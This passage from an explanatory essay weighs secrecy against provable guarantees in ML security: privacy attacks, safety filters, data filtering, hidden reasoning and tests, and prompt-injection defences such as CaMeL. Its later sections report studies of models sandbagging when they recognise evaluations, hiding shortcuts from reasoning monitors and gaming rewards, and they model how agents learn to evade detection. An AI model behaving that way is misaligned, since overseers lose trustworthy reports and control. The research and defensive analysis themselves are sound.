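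Another defence limited how much any one website could contribute to the tokenizer. Attackers scored 0.523 against it with a vocabulary of 12,000 pieces, but 0.725 with 200,000, a size more typical of real products. Someone who tested only the smaller vocabulary might have thought the defence worked. Jain and colleagues did not test a differentially private tokenizer, which would add noise to the counts during training, so their study can't show whether a guarantee would be practical there.

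Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct what the training data looked like, such as the face of a person the model can name. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) examined nine defences and several ordinary training methods. Researchers had usually tested such defences with one attack at fixed settings. Smith and colleagues made a few generic changes to the attack and counted how often a separate classifier recognised the right person in the reconstruction.

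On FaceScrub, the celebrity collection that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used, the new settings raised the attack's success rate from 10.5% to 69.2% against a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against another, Trap-MID. The Trap-MID figure is higher than the 82.3% that the standard attack achieved against an undefended model. The new settings also raised the rate for the undefended model, to 96.9%, so both defences still had some effect. On a second collection of faces, the rate against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, so the increase also depended on the data.

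The results also depended on the classifier. For one adversarially trained model, one classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces and another recognised 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues also found that models that are harder to fool with small changes to a picture tend to reveal more about their training data. The only method that their changes hardly affected works by making the model easier to fool, and they don't consider it a practical defence. Protecting privacy may therefore reduce a model's robustness as well as its accuracy. None of the models in the study used differential privacy.

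*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GHOST, a defence that has done better against adaptive attackers. It is meant for organisations that train a language model together by sharing gradients instead of text, since attackers can often rebuild the text from the gradients. GHOST replaces each word or word fragment with one that the model represents similarly but that means something different to people. For example, a sentence about stalled negotiations became "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions".

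Feng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had fully recovered this scrambled text and knew every detail of GHOST. They tried five ways to reconstruct the original, including training a language model on pairs of scrambled and original sentences. No attempt scored above 0.29 on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words). Without any defence, a leading attack on the gradients scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on text-generating models.

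This is much better evidence than a static evaluation, but Feng and colleagues chose all five attacks themselves, and nobody knows how well a larger model trained on more pairs would do. Word overlap is also an average, so a low score could hide a recovered name or diagnosis. The paper includes a theorem about protection but, like the proofs for InstaHide and SELENA, it doesn't establish what the user needs to know. It shows only that the gradients of the original and scrambled text differ by less than some constant, while proving protection would require showing that they differ by more than some minimum.

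GHOST also lowered the accuracy of nine models by between 2 and 25 percentage points on a test of whether film reviews are positive. Adding noise to the gradients often lowered accuracy more. For example, one model fell from 92% to 56% with noise and to 82% with GHOST. But Feng and colleagues do not give an ε for the noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose under a guarantee of any particular strength.

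### The cost for language models

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, gives a better idea of how much capability a model loses to differential privacy. It has a billion parameters, and Google trained it from scratch with differential privacy at ε ≤ 2. Google judged it about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2. On one trivia test it answered about 11% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size. The two models differ in other ways, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

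It makes sense that trivia suffered badly. If a fact appears only once in the training text, the guarantee prevents the model from depending much on the passage that contains it. This is desirable when the fact is somebody's phone number but not when it is the date of an obscure battle, and the training procedure can't distinguish between the two.

Developers can reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy by training on public text first and adding the privacy noise only when they train further on private records. The guarantee then covers only the private records. Public web text can also contain personal details, and the noise added later does not protect people who never agreed to the use of that text.

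### Large epsilons, wrong units and faulty code

In practice, the strength of a guarantee depends on choices that users rarely see. Aerni and colleagues mention deployments with an ε of around 50. At that value e^ε has 22 digits, so the basic formula puts almost no limit on what an attacker can do. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that such a system may still protect people fairly well, but its owner has to test it against strong adaptive attacks to find out, as with a defence that has no proof.

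A guarantee with a small ε can also mislead if it covers the wrong unit of data. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The model can reveal very little about a secret that appears in one sequence, but if the same secret appears in hundreds of emails, the model may learn it without violating the guarantee.

The problem is clearer in face recognition. The original FaceScrub collection has about 200 pictures of each celebrity, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for each picture could weaken to about ε = 200 for each person. Model inversion threatens the person, because it recovers what somebody looks like rather than a particular photograph. The data holder could count all of a person's pictures as one record, but a recogniser with a strong guarantee of that kind couldn't reliably name anyone, because it would have to behave almost the same way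 whether or not it had been trained on their pictures.

Finally, the program may not do what the proof assumes. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested published code that was supposed to provide ε = 0.21. They ran membership inference against many models and showed that the true ε was at least 2.79. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that raises the limit on the attacker's true positive rate from about 0.12% to at least 1.6%.

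Weak random numbers can do even more damage. Carlini and colleagues checked their reconstructions of the InstaHide challenge images against the originals, which could be recovered because of a flaw in the program's random number generator. The same kind of flaw would ruin DP-SGD, because an attacker who can predict the noise can subtract it. Tests like the one on the faulty code can catch some of these errors by proving that a claimed ε is too low, but they can't prove that it is correct.

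## Whether keeping the defence secret helps

Someone who trains a model with DP-SGD has to hide only the private records and the random draws made during training. The code, the noise level and the finished model can be public without weakening the guarantee. Obfuscations often depend on hiding more. Some researchers argue that a secret defence is harder to beat than a public one, but whether they are right depends on what the defender hides.

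### Four things a defender can hide

A defender can hide a key or fresh random numbers, the design of the defence, its parameters, or its existence. Some of these are much easier to replace than others once an attacker discovers them.

| What the defender hides | Example | What happens after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A key or fresh randomness | the random shares in a masked chip | the chip draws new shares for the next encryption anyway |
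| The design | how a tool computes its perturbations | the tool's makers need a new method |
| The parameters | a detector's weights, or a table that swaps pixel values | the owner has to retrain the detector or compute another table |
| The fact that a defence exists | whether a company has hardened its image classifier | the company can't hide the fact again without changing the classifier |

An attacker who can retrain may not need the secret to leak, because a model can learn a fixed transformation, such as the pixel table, from examples. Anyone can also download and study a public tool such as Fawkes. Neither method reveals random numbers that the defender draws independently each time.

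### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon allowed

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs distinguished a cipher for a brief exchange between a few people from one that an army's commanders would use indefinitely. Many ingenious schemes could serve the first purpose, but he set six requirements for the second. The best known is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

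By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant that of the tables, code dictionaries and devices that people needed to use the system, not that of the key. If too many people carried these, every battle might expose them. During Napoleon's war in Spain, for instance, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his side retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to replace its code dictionary with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

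Some experts replied that wartime orders stay sensitive for only three or four hours, so a cipher only needs to resist for that long. Kerckhoffs answered that a besieged commander's report to a relieving army may stay sensitive for much longer. Besides, once the enemy deciphers one message, they can immediately read every later message sent with the same key.

Another of the six requirements is that correspondents can change the key whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this requirement. A key is small and easy to replace, which helps explain why it may be secret when the design may not. By that standard, a large model's weights are more like the army's code dictionary than like a key. Kerckhoffs also warned against relying on frequent key changes during a long campaign.

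Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of secrecy, put the rule more bluntly as "The enemy knows the system being used". His *Communication theory of secrecy systems* (1949) lists invisible ink and other ways of concealing that a message exists as a separate type of system, so the maxim doesn't settle whether hiding the existence of a defence is useful.

Both rules allow a defender to hide the design. A bank can keep its encryption software private, as long as the cipher would still be secure if someone published the software.

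### Attackers who have to work it out

Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but unlimited ingenuity, so if an efficient attack exists, somebody will find and program it. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) objects that real attackers first have to work out the attack, and may fail.

A child-proof lock has no key and protects a toddler only because the toddler can't work out the mechanism. Copy protection on DVDs depended on something similar. Every disc had to carry its own decryption key so that players could show the film, and the industry relied on most viewers not knowing where to look. Programmers then reverse-engineered the system, and the industry spent years in court against the people who wrote and distributed the resulting program. Child-proof locks have lasted better, partly because a toddler who learns to open one doesn't spread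 the method to others.

Pavlovic proposes a measure of how hard an attack is to invent, which he calls logical complexity. It is roughly the number of steps taken by the shortest program that turns the system's code into the attack's code. A system would be secure in this sense if that number were very large for every attack. His example is an imaginary cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture is true, so a proof probably exists and the attack may exist too, but nobody has found the proof.

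This argument supports secret designs less than it seems to. Pavlovic assumes that the attacker can read the system's code, because disguising how a program works has proved so difficult. In his example the attack is obscure, and neither the attacker nor the defender knows it. AES is similar, since its design is public and nobody has found a practical way to break it. But Pavlovic doesn't construct a usable system of this kind, and attackers' ingenuity isn't fixed. Carlini and Nasr used about $100,000 worth of AI to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, which suggests that attackers can now buy some of the ingenuity they need.

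He also describes a game in which two players with equal forces fight over territory. A defender who guards a compact circle and only reacts will lose, because the attacker can see where the defence is weakest. Giving up some ground to lure the attacker in lets the defender see the next attack coming and win in the long run. The game assumes that the attacker takes every bait and that the defender has ground to spare. Even if both assumptions hold, the game shows the value of studying the attacker, which a defender can do with a completely public design.

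### Telling the attacker whether a model is defended

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tests whether it helps an attacker to know only whether a model is defended. A company runs an image classifier that it may or may not have defended against perturbed images. The attacker wants the classifier to make a mistake but can't see or query it in advance, so they compute the perturbation on a surrogate model.

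One study ran nine attacks on two image collections, using 181 models, 18 of them as surrogates on which the attack images were made. Attackers generally did better when the surrogate matched the target. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets misclassified an average of 77.4% of images when the surrogate was also undefended, but only 26.8% when it was a typical defended model. Defended targets misclassified 14.8% with an undefended surrogate and 21.3% with a defended one.

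The value of secrecy then depends on how each side expects the other to choose. These are the error rates for one of the stronger attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Attacker's surrogate | Company's model undefended | Company's model defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the simultaneous game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. If the company always used a defended model, the attacker would use a defended surrogate too, and the error rate would be 36.41%. The company does slightly better by randomly using an undefended model 21.53% of the time, because a defended surrogate is then sometimes the wrong choice for the attacker. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its odds, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time and the error rate is 36.07%.

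In the sequential game, the company chooses first and announces its choice. The attacker always matches it, so the company's best option is the defended model, with an error rate of 36.41%. Disclosure therefore raises the company's error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about three more errors per 1,000 attacked images. It raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

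Even this small disadvantage arises only because the company in the sequential game must announce a single choice. It could instead publish its odds, make a new random choice for each image, and keep each result secret. In the ImageNet example, either surrogate would then give the attacker an error rate of 36.07%, the same as in the simultaneous game. The company would have to hide only the random choices, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, but their result is compatible with a fully public design.

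Secrecy helps far more against an attacker who doesn't think about the defence. If the ImageNet company secretly used a defended model every time, an attacker who assumed it was undefended would cause an error rate of 30.01% instead of 36.41%. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, the difference is almost 14 percentage points. Researchers made the same mistake in earlier evaluations of such attacks, which used only undefended surrogates and so made defended models look safer than they were. But an attacker can correct it without a leak by trying a defended surrogate. The games also allow the attacker only one attempt. With two, the attacker could submit an image made with each surrogate and would have less need to know which model the company used.

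### Who bothers to examine a closed system

The games of Fenaux and colleagues have no outsiders who look for flaws in order to get them fixed. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) includes such people in its model. The players are good hackers, who report the flaws they find, and bad hackers, who exploit or sell them. Each hacker examines at most one system. Examining a closed system reduces the hacker's payoff by some amount k, because the hacker must first work out how it functions or risk being sued. Examining an open system carries no such penalty. If several hackers choose the same system, more skilled ones are more likely to find the flaw first. Bad hackers gain more from success than good ones do.

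In one example, two equally skilled hackers, each with a 20% chance of being bad, choose between examining an open system and a closed one. A flaw is worth $10,000 to a bad hacker and $3,000 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs $2,000. In equilibrium, good hackers choose the open system and bad hackers choose the closed one. A bad hacker expects to make $7,000 from the closed system, where there is probably no rival, compared with $6,000 from the open one. A good hacker expects $700 from the closed system and $1,800 from the open one. Bad hackers therefore never find the open system's flaw first, but there is a 36% chance that at least one hacker is bad and exploits the closed system.

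Secrecy drives away good hackers who would have helped. The closed system's owner hopes the $2,000 will deter attackers, but good hackers have less to gain, so it deters them first.

The result reverses if examining the closed system costs enough. At a cost of $6,000, a bad hacker would make at most $4,000 from the closed system but could expect $5,000 from the open one, even if a rival chose it too. Nobody would examine the closed system, so its flaw would stay hidden. For this reason, Park and Park's proof for two hackers requires the reward for a bad hacker to be at least twice the cost of examination.

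Their main theorem covers many systems and an uncertain number of hackers, whose motivation varies. If there are enough hackers, and a bad hacker is more likely than a good one to be very highly motivated, every closed system is more likely than any open one to have its flaw found first by a bad hacker. In examples where 20% of hackers are bad and stand to gain twice as much on average as good ones, 28 hackers or fewer are enough. If bad hackers' average gain is only about 5% higher, the number calculated to be enough ranges from 15 to 4,303, depending on the cost of examining a system and how much skill matters. These numbers are cautious upper limits.

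The theorem for very large numbers of hackers assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. If everybody has to pay even a little, the theorem may fail, though Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers. The model also assumes that good and bad hackers pay the same price, so it doesn't cover a company that keeps its design from the public but shows it to selected researchers.

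The model ends when somebody finds the flaw, and it assumes that a good hacker's report leads to a repair. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than developers can fix them. They argue that this strengthens their result, because good hackers gain less from reporting a flaw that may go unfixed. But slow repairs also weaken the reason for wanting good hackers to find flaws first, because a bad hacker can still find a flaw that has been reported but not repaired.

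### Secrecy as one layer

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) take a more moderate position in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, although Park also co-wrote the game-theoretic paper. They accept that hiding how a system works may make an attacker's job harder if the system already has the best available protection. They object to obscurity as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security and because hidden systems tend to get worse over time without outside criticism.

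The alternative that Hall and colleagues offer still allows temporary secrecy. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the developer privately first and publishes once there has been time for a repair. For new ciphers, NIST runs competitions in which every candidate's full description is public. Hall and colleagues also repeat a warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix the flaws those people find.

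The history of anonymised data shows the benefits and limits of openness. Companies and governments published records without names, believing this protected people. Despite years of criticism, organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers identified people in the data. Those attacks changed research practice and helped lead to differential privacy, but they didn't help the people whose records were already public.

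Hall and colleagues mention one possible exception to their view, for which they know of no good parallel in security. People who know exactly how a system scores them may learn to raise the score without doing what it was supposed to measure. Exams may offer a partial answer. A school can publish the syllabus and keep only the questions secret, like a cryptographic key, then write new ones each year. A scoring rule that its owner can't replace would be harder to protect this way.

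When a model is trained on private data, its owner may have to keep the weights secret even if the design is public. Hall and colleagues point out that how a model works depends on its training data, so publishing the weights may expose that data. Differential privacy with a small ε removes most of this need for secrecy, because its guarantee already assumes that the attacker has the weights.

### Where the models conflict

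Pavlovic disagrees with Park and Park about the effect of making a system harder to understand. Pavlovic emphasises the attackers who give up, while Park and Park emphasise the good hackers who give up. Either effect can be larger. In the example above, raising the cost of examining the system from $2,000 to $6,000 was enough to make secrecy helpful instead of harmful. A small company also loses little scrutiny by keeping its defence secret if no outside researcher would ever examine its product.

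Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study that could settle whether keeping a defence secret helps. Such a study would be hard to do, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a closed system if it had been open. The security community prefers openness mainly because of long experience. The cases in earlier sections can't replace a rigorous study, but they fit that experience. InstaHide, for example, was broken soon after its designers published a precise challenge.

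Park and Park do not contradict Fenaux and colleagues, because they study different questions. One is who finds a flaw first when outsiders can look for it and the owner can then repair it. The other is whether an attacker with a single attempt benefits from knowing the company's choice. A company could follow both by publishing its defence for years of outside testing while secretly choosing at random which of two models will classify each image.

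Scrutiny is useful mainly because it leads to repairs, so it helps defenders who can make them much more than those who can't. A chip maker can correct the next version and a bank can replace a cipher, but an artist can't repair the perturbation in a picture that forgers have already downloaded. Publishing an attack on Glaze doesn't help that picture and may attract more forgers. It does help artists who haven't yet posted their work, because they can decide whether to post it with a better idea of what the tool will do. Keeping the weakness secret might not have protected the downloaded picture either, since Hönig and colleagues used only techniques that were already public.

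## What this implies for AI safety measures that rely on obscurity

A company that runs a model on its own computers is in the bank's position, because it can replace a weak safeguard for every user at once. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is in the artist's position, because it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A safeguard that is sensible on a hosted model may therefore be nearly useless in a released one.

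### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it hides | Who can train against it | Can the defender still respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on a hosted model | the filter's parameters | nobody directly, since users can only send messages | yes, for all later messages |
| Suppressing knowledge in a released model | knowledge the model still has | anyone who downloads the model | not in downloaded copies |
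| Leaving knowledge out of the training data | nothing, since the model never learned it | anyone who downloads the model and has the missing material | not in downloaded copies |
| Withholding or altering reasoning text | how the model reached its answer | anyone who collects the model's outputs | only for later outputs |
| Unpublished tests | the questions and the scoring | the developer of the tested model, and the model itself during training | yes, by writing new questions |

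### Filters on hosted models

A defence's success in its designers' own tests is weak evidence that it is secure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Anthropic tests its filters by offering people money to get past them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the latest version, built to stop the company's Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It checks each answer together with the message that prompted it, whereas an earlier version checked the two separately. A check that takes little compute, based on the model's internal activity, screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines whatever looks suspicious.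 The system flagged 500 exchanges per million in real traffic, compared with 3,800 per million for the earlier version.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions. Nobody found one that produced answers to all eight as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is good evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that other attackers would fail. An intermediate version had also held up in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find methods that defeated it on most questions.

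Attackers may also have to accept worse answers. Two attacks on the earlier version cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The Glaze team made a similar argument about forgers. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by the drop in accuracy, because it varied so much between the two attacks that somebody could probably find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

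Anthropic has published the design but kept the filter's parameters secret. Users therefore can't train against the filter privately, as a facial recognition company can against Fawkes, and have to send messages that Anthropic can monitor. Cunningham and colleagues justify the system as practical, but write that "no defenses are perfectly robust" and expect attackers to keep inventing new methods. The comparison with spam filters fits better here than it did for Glaze. But an update can't take back an answer that somebody has already received, so the value of the filter depends on how much harm the first successful attacker could do.

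### Suppressing knowledge or leaving it out

Developers who release a model's weights can't rely on filters, since whoever runs the model can leave them out. Developers can instead suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it, or remove the relevant material from the training data beforehand. Suppression usually leaves the knowledge in the model, hidden by what some researchers call a "wrapper", and a few hundred steps of further training have undone earlier suppression methods.

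In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering the training data as an alternative to suppressing knowledge, using language models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list based on biology papers with possible weapons uses. This removed about 8% of the main training set without noticeably harming the models' general abilities. The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the kind of text they had left out. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with suppressed knowledge. Suppression also wore off quickly under further training unrelated to biology, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge.

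The longest of these runs took 10,000 steps but cost little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who has suitable text and knows how to train a model could reverse the filtering for less than $100 of computing. They also tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of language. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The cost of that training rose with the size of the model, but was only about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

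The two studies measure durability against different standards. Filtering lasts much longer than suppression, but a determined group with the right data could easily afford to reverse it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. While training a model on filtered text, they paused every 50 steps to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. With a model of about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's predictions of medical text. For a model a ninth of the size, the increase was only threefold, so the method may work better on larger models. But the 20-fold increase started from a very small amount. The attacker needed about 2.1 million tokens, equivalent to perhaps 15 or 20 books,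 or 0.01% of the model's original training text.

Differential privacy avoids this problem because the attacker can't go back to the private records. The material missing from a filtered model, however, is often in published papers, so an attacker can get it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can also use dangerous information provided in a prompt. This could be an advantage on a hosted model, since the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

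A model trained on data with a dangerous subject filtered out might not recognise questions about that subject, and so might not refuse them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtered models could still identify the missing subject almost as well as unfiltered ones. Training them to refuse questions about it worked better than it did for unfiltered models if the filter had removed individual tokens, but worse if it had removed whole documents. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, preferably by removing tokens rather than whole documents.

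Outsiders can't easily check how well commercial developers filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned such filtering, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

### Reasoning text that student models could copy

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A competitor who collects this reasoning can train a "student" model to imitate it, so the developer may withhold the reasoning, show only a summary, or alter it so that students learn less from it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

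Withholding the text works somewhat like padding packets to a fixed size, because no training method can recover details that never leave the company. But the answers still reflect the reasoning, and a student model can learn from enough of them. Altered text is more like unlearnable examples, because it must stay readable for paying customers, and the competitor can keep it and try one training method after another. The developer can change the alteration in future outputs, but not in the million answers the competitor has already saved. Experiments on unlearnable pictures may not carry over exactly to text, but they give a developer little reason to count on lasting protection.

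Delaying a copy could still be useful, because a developer's lead over its competitors may last only months. A delay that long can protect most of the lead's value, as with an illustrator's commissions.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes safety research harder. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls reasoning text "a boon for AI safety researchers", although it mainly warns that the text may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. If the developer withholds the reasoning, only its own staff can check it. Altering the reasoning may be worse, because outside researchers could end up studying text the model never wrote.

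### Tests that nobody outside has seen

Testers keep their questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but every score they report reveals something about the questions.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which behaves safely in 80% of situations. The developer tests them all on the same 100 hidden scenarios and releases the one with the best score. If the results vary independently, luck alone will raise the best score to about 87%, even though nobody has seen the scenarios. The tester can prevent this by using new scenarios for the final version. Dwork and Roth's warning about giving too many accurate answers also applies here.

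The tester moves last if the developer has finished training. If the developer retrains the model to improve its score, the developer moves last, and the old questions may no longer be a fair test even if they never leaked.

The model itself can also take hidden tests into account. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model, given an impossible coding task, considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer and whether they will catch what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms in them. If a model behaves differently when it expects a test, keeping the questions secret is not enough. The tester must also hide that a test is taking place, and that secrecy is much harder to restore once the model has learned to recognise the signs of a test.

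### When the model under training is the learner

In the cases so far, a person decides to retrain a model against a defence. A model can also learn to evade a safeguard during its own training, without anyone intending it, if evasion earns a higher score.

Google found an example of this in a small training run, not part of any product, in which a model's written reasoning had affected its score. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts taken without being mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the decline probably happened because the reasoning affected the score.

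Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in training and didn't mention 112 of them. If the total rose by 26%, it would later take 1,260 and not mention about 459. Somebody who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a drop from 888 to about 801 and report an improvement, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

Baum (2026) explains the incentive to evade detection in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a task, and breaking a safety rule raises its chance of success from 40% to 90%. Breaking the rule then gains it 5 points on average. If a monitor catches 20% of violations and deducts 20 points for each one it catches, the average penalty is 4 points, so the agent still does better by breaking the rule. Doubling the deduction to 40 points removes this advantage,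 but only until the agent learns to avoid detection. Once the monitor catches only 10% of violations, the average penalty is 4 points again, so more training can make the agent less safe in this situation.

Baum doubts that separate training in good behaviour would solve the problem, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one. A better monitor helps but leaves the incentive in place. The argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often agents find such violations in real training runs, though something similar happened in Google's run.

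Keeping a model's written reasoning out of the scoring doesn't guarantee that it stays honest either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models trained with a common penalty for departing from their earlier behaviour learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were solving the problem. Developers who use written reasoning as a safety check therefore have to test whether it still matches what the model does.

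### What designers can prove about an agent

Designers can prove useful guarantees against prompt injection (instructions planted in untrusted text) by restricting what that text can make an agent do. These guarantees don't require the model to recognise an attack.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) summarises a paper that describes six such designs. In all of them, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In the strictest design, the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. This makes it immune to planted instructions but also prevents it from reading emails.

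A looser design lets the agent read untrusted text after it has fixed its plan. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry might change the content of the message, but can't change who receives it. Such an agent can't carry out a request like "do whatever this email asks", because it would have to read the email before making a plan.

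Other designs limit how much information can pass from untrusted text to the rest of the system. To find this month's invoices, for example, a separate model can read each file and report only yes or no. A malicious file can then corrupt only one answer. The paper also suggests letting a coding agent see the names of functions in untrusted documentation, up to 30 characters each. Willison wonders whether that is safe. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, while 30 characters chosen from lower-case letters, digits and underscores can carry about 156 bits, perhaps enough for a short instruction.

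CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a program that says which tools to use and when. The other reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the resulting property control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool use must follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text may affect which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new one. This holds however cleverly the attacker words the text, so an attacker gains nothing by training a model to write more persuasive instructions.

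The property doesn't protect the data that moves through an approved plan. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, a malicious page can still make the summary false. CaMeL can also enforce rules about data, such as a ban on sending private files to people who aren't allowed to see them, but somebody has to write those rules. The proof also doesn't cover the model that writes the program. If training has taught that model to take shortcuts, it can put them in the program.

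The guarantee also may not hold when protected agents work together. Differential privacy weakens at a known rate as releases accumulate, but Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can lose control-flow integrity even if each agent has it. This can happen when one agent treats text as untrusted but passes it to another that treats it as an instruction. The researchers' repair keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels throughout the system.

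In their tests, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. The repair may matter more than the drop from 0.2% to zero suggests, because 0.2% is a benchmark average and an attacker who knew about the gap might succeed much more often. The repaired system completed fewer legitimate tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

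### Why a harmful answer is harder to define

Differential privacy concerns whether a record was in the data, and control-flow integrity concerns whether an agent kept to its plan. A computer can check both. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an answer is harmful. The same paragraph about toxic gases could help a safety inspector or a poisoner, and might tell an expert nothing new.

To score their testers, Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each forbidden question. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unprotected model's answer. If the unprotected answer met 20, an answer that met 10 would count as harmful and one that met 9 would not. The rule is reasonable for comparing filters, but even a proof that no answer could meet 10 criteria would rule out harm only to the extent that the list captures it.

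Measuring dangerous knowledge is also difficult. O'Brien and colleagues used a public four-option multiple-choice test and found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They had to set aside questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology.

Hall and colleagues point out that the security requirements of even simple systems may be too complex to describe fully. They recommend working with simplified models and stating both what a system protects against and what it doesn't. The proof for CaMeL fits this advice because it provides a precise guarantee about tool use and none about whether the agent's answers are true or harmless.

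### Layers first or guarantees first

Many developers combine safeguards because each one is imperfect. Google's safety report lists model training, filters during use, monitoring after launch and special access for trusted users. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. But attackers look for methods that defeat all the layers, so failures tend to occur together. If an attack that passes the first layer has an even chance of passing each of the other two, one attack in 40 gets through. The three-layer filter that Mohanty and colleagues tested gave no protection against an attacker who knew its design.

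Layered defences are more useful when the layers fail for different reasons. Cunningham and colleagues found that checks on a model's internal activity and separate classifiers seem to pick up different signs of harm, and that combining them works better than using either alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and suppression also complement each other, although no combination they tried withstood every attack. Monitoring gives the developer a chance to notice a successful attack and respond, which another filter can't do.

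The paper summarised by Willison argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so it recommends restricting what an agent can do to get them. This makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use, but the protection doesn't depend on how many attacks the designer has imagined.

Which approach has the stronger case depends on how much harm a single failure would do and whether an exact rule can prevent it. An agent with access to all of a company's email could send everything to a stranger in one step, and a rule restricting recipients can block that. No such rule is available for a chatbot that answers chemistry questions, so its developer has to rely on layers of defences and keep updating them. A hosted agent can have both kinds of protection.

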